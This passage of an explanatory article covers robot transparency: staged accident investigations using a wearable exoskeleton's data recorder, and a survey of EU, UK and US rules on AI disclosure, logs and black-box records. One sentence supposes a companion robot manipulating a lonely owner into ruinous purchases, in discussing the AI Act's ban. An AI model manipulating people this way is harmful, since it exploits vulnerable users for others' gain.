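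Two investigators from Oxford, who knew nothing about the scenario, inspected the scene, read the recorder's data and interviewed the witnesses, whose accounts were not always reliable. Winfield reports that they correctly worked out what part the robot had played. He withheld the details so he could repeat the exercise with new volunteers.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of a second accident, staged that February. "Paul", a warehouse worker, wore a powered suit that helped him lift boxes. He got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Later, while Paul was working alone against advice, a box fell on his face. The suit's recorder was meant to store 12 values a second, half about the elbow joints and half from sensors that detect the wearer's muscle activity. The muscle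 sensors' data unintentionally did not reach the recorder that day.

In the case of the falling box, all the values in the record dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators concluded that the suit had lost power. The zeros could also have meant that the recorder had lost contact with its sensors, but a power failure fitted Paul's account that the suit stopped responding and the paramedic's trouble moving Paul's arm. The manager's theory had been that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

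The record showed no arm movement by the suit during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his colleague, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle data. Because this data was missing, they recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

Both exercises suggest that investigators can use such a recorder, but neither measured how much it helps. No second team investigated the same accident without the data, and the recorder's designers ran the trials. The suit's record also had only one entry per second, so it could have missed a pause as short as the Cruise robotaxi's first stop.

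### What the law requires

IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. In the European Union, several laws already require, or will soon require, some disclosure from robots or their makers.

| EU law | What it covers | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that a person is dealing with an AI | That person | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, known risks and logs | Organisations that use high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
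| Machinery Regulation | Records of certain safety-related decisions, kept for a year | National authorities, on a reasoned request | 20 January 2027 |
| Data Act | Data that a connected product generates in use | The product's user | 12 September 2025 |

Article 50 applies to any robot whose AI interacts directly with people, but the robot's makers don't have to tell people about the AI when it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A medicine robot on wheels is obviously a machine, but it may be less obvious that software is choosing its words, since a person could be speaking through it from a call centre. The duty resembles the modest reading of the EPSRC rule, and a robot can meet it without explaining anything it does.

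The AI Act also bans some forms of deception. Since February 2025, companies may not sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulation, or by exploiting their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could cover a companion robot that pressured a lonely owner into ruinous purchases, but probably not one that only appeared fond of her.

Article 13 requires more than Article 50, but covers only high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems. They now start in December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recognising people's emotions from their faces or voices. They start in August 2028 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws, including some medical devices. A robot that carries tablets and follows hand-written safety rules may not count as high-risk.

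When Article 13 applies, the system must be transparent enough for its "deployer" to interpret its output and use it properly. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A care company that provides the robot must therefore receive the instructions, but if the woman who lives with the robot buys it for herself, Article 13 gives her no such right.

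The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a black box. Software that performs a safety function in a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded. The phrase is aimed at machine learning, though it is debatable whether it covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. The authorities may use these records only to check that the machine complies with the regulation, so the rule gives an injured owner no access to them. Machines must also keep a log of interventions and safety software updates for five years after each update. The regulation excludes many household appliances, possibly including some home robots.

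The machinery regulation also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to its operators in a way they can understand, for example "what it is going to do and why". A spoken sentence would probably be enough. The regulation doesn't require the machine to show which rules and sensor readings led to the action.

The Data Act helps the owner more directly by letting her request the data that her connected robot generates. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to design new products so that this data is easily accessible. It would probably include the floor sensor's readings, but not necessarily what the robot's software inferred from them. Small manufacturers are exempt.

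Rules for driverless cars focus on crashes and do not cover robots in homes or hospitals. A US federal regulation specifies what a car's event data recorder must store, such as speed and braking, but does not require carmakers to fit a recorder or to record why the driving software acted as it did. A separate NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for self-driving companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, the kind of conduct at issue after the Cruise collision. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to bring it fully into force in 2027.

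No law described here requires a live display of a robot's decisions, a "why did you just do that?" button or a plan that its owner can inspect. The medicine robot's maker could obey all these laws and still sell a robot that stands in the hallway without explaining why. The owner could request the floor sensor's data and work out the next day that the rug caused the problem, but she would already have missed her evening tablets.
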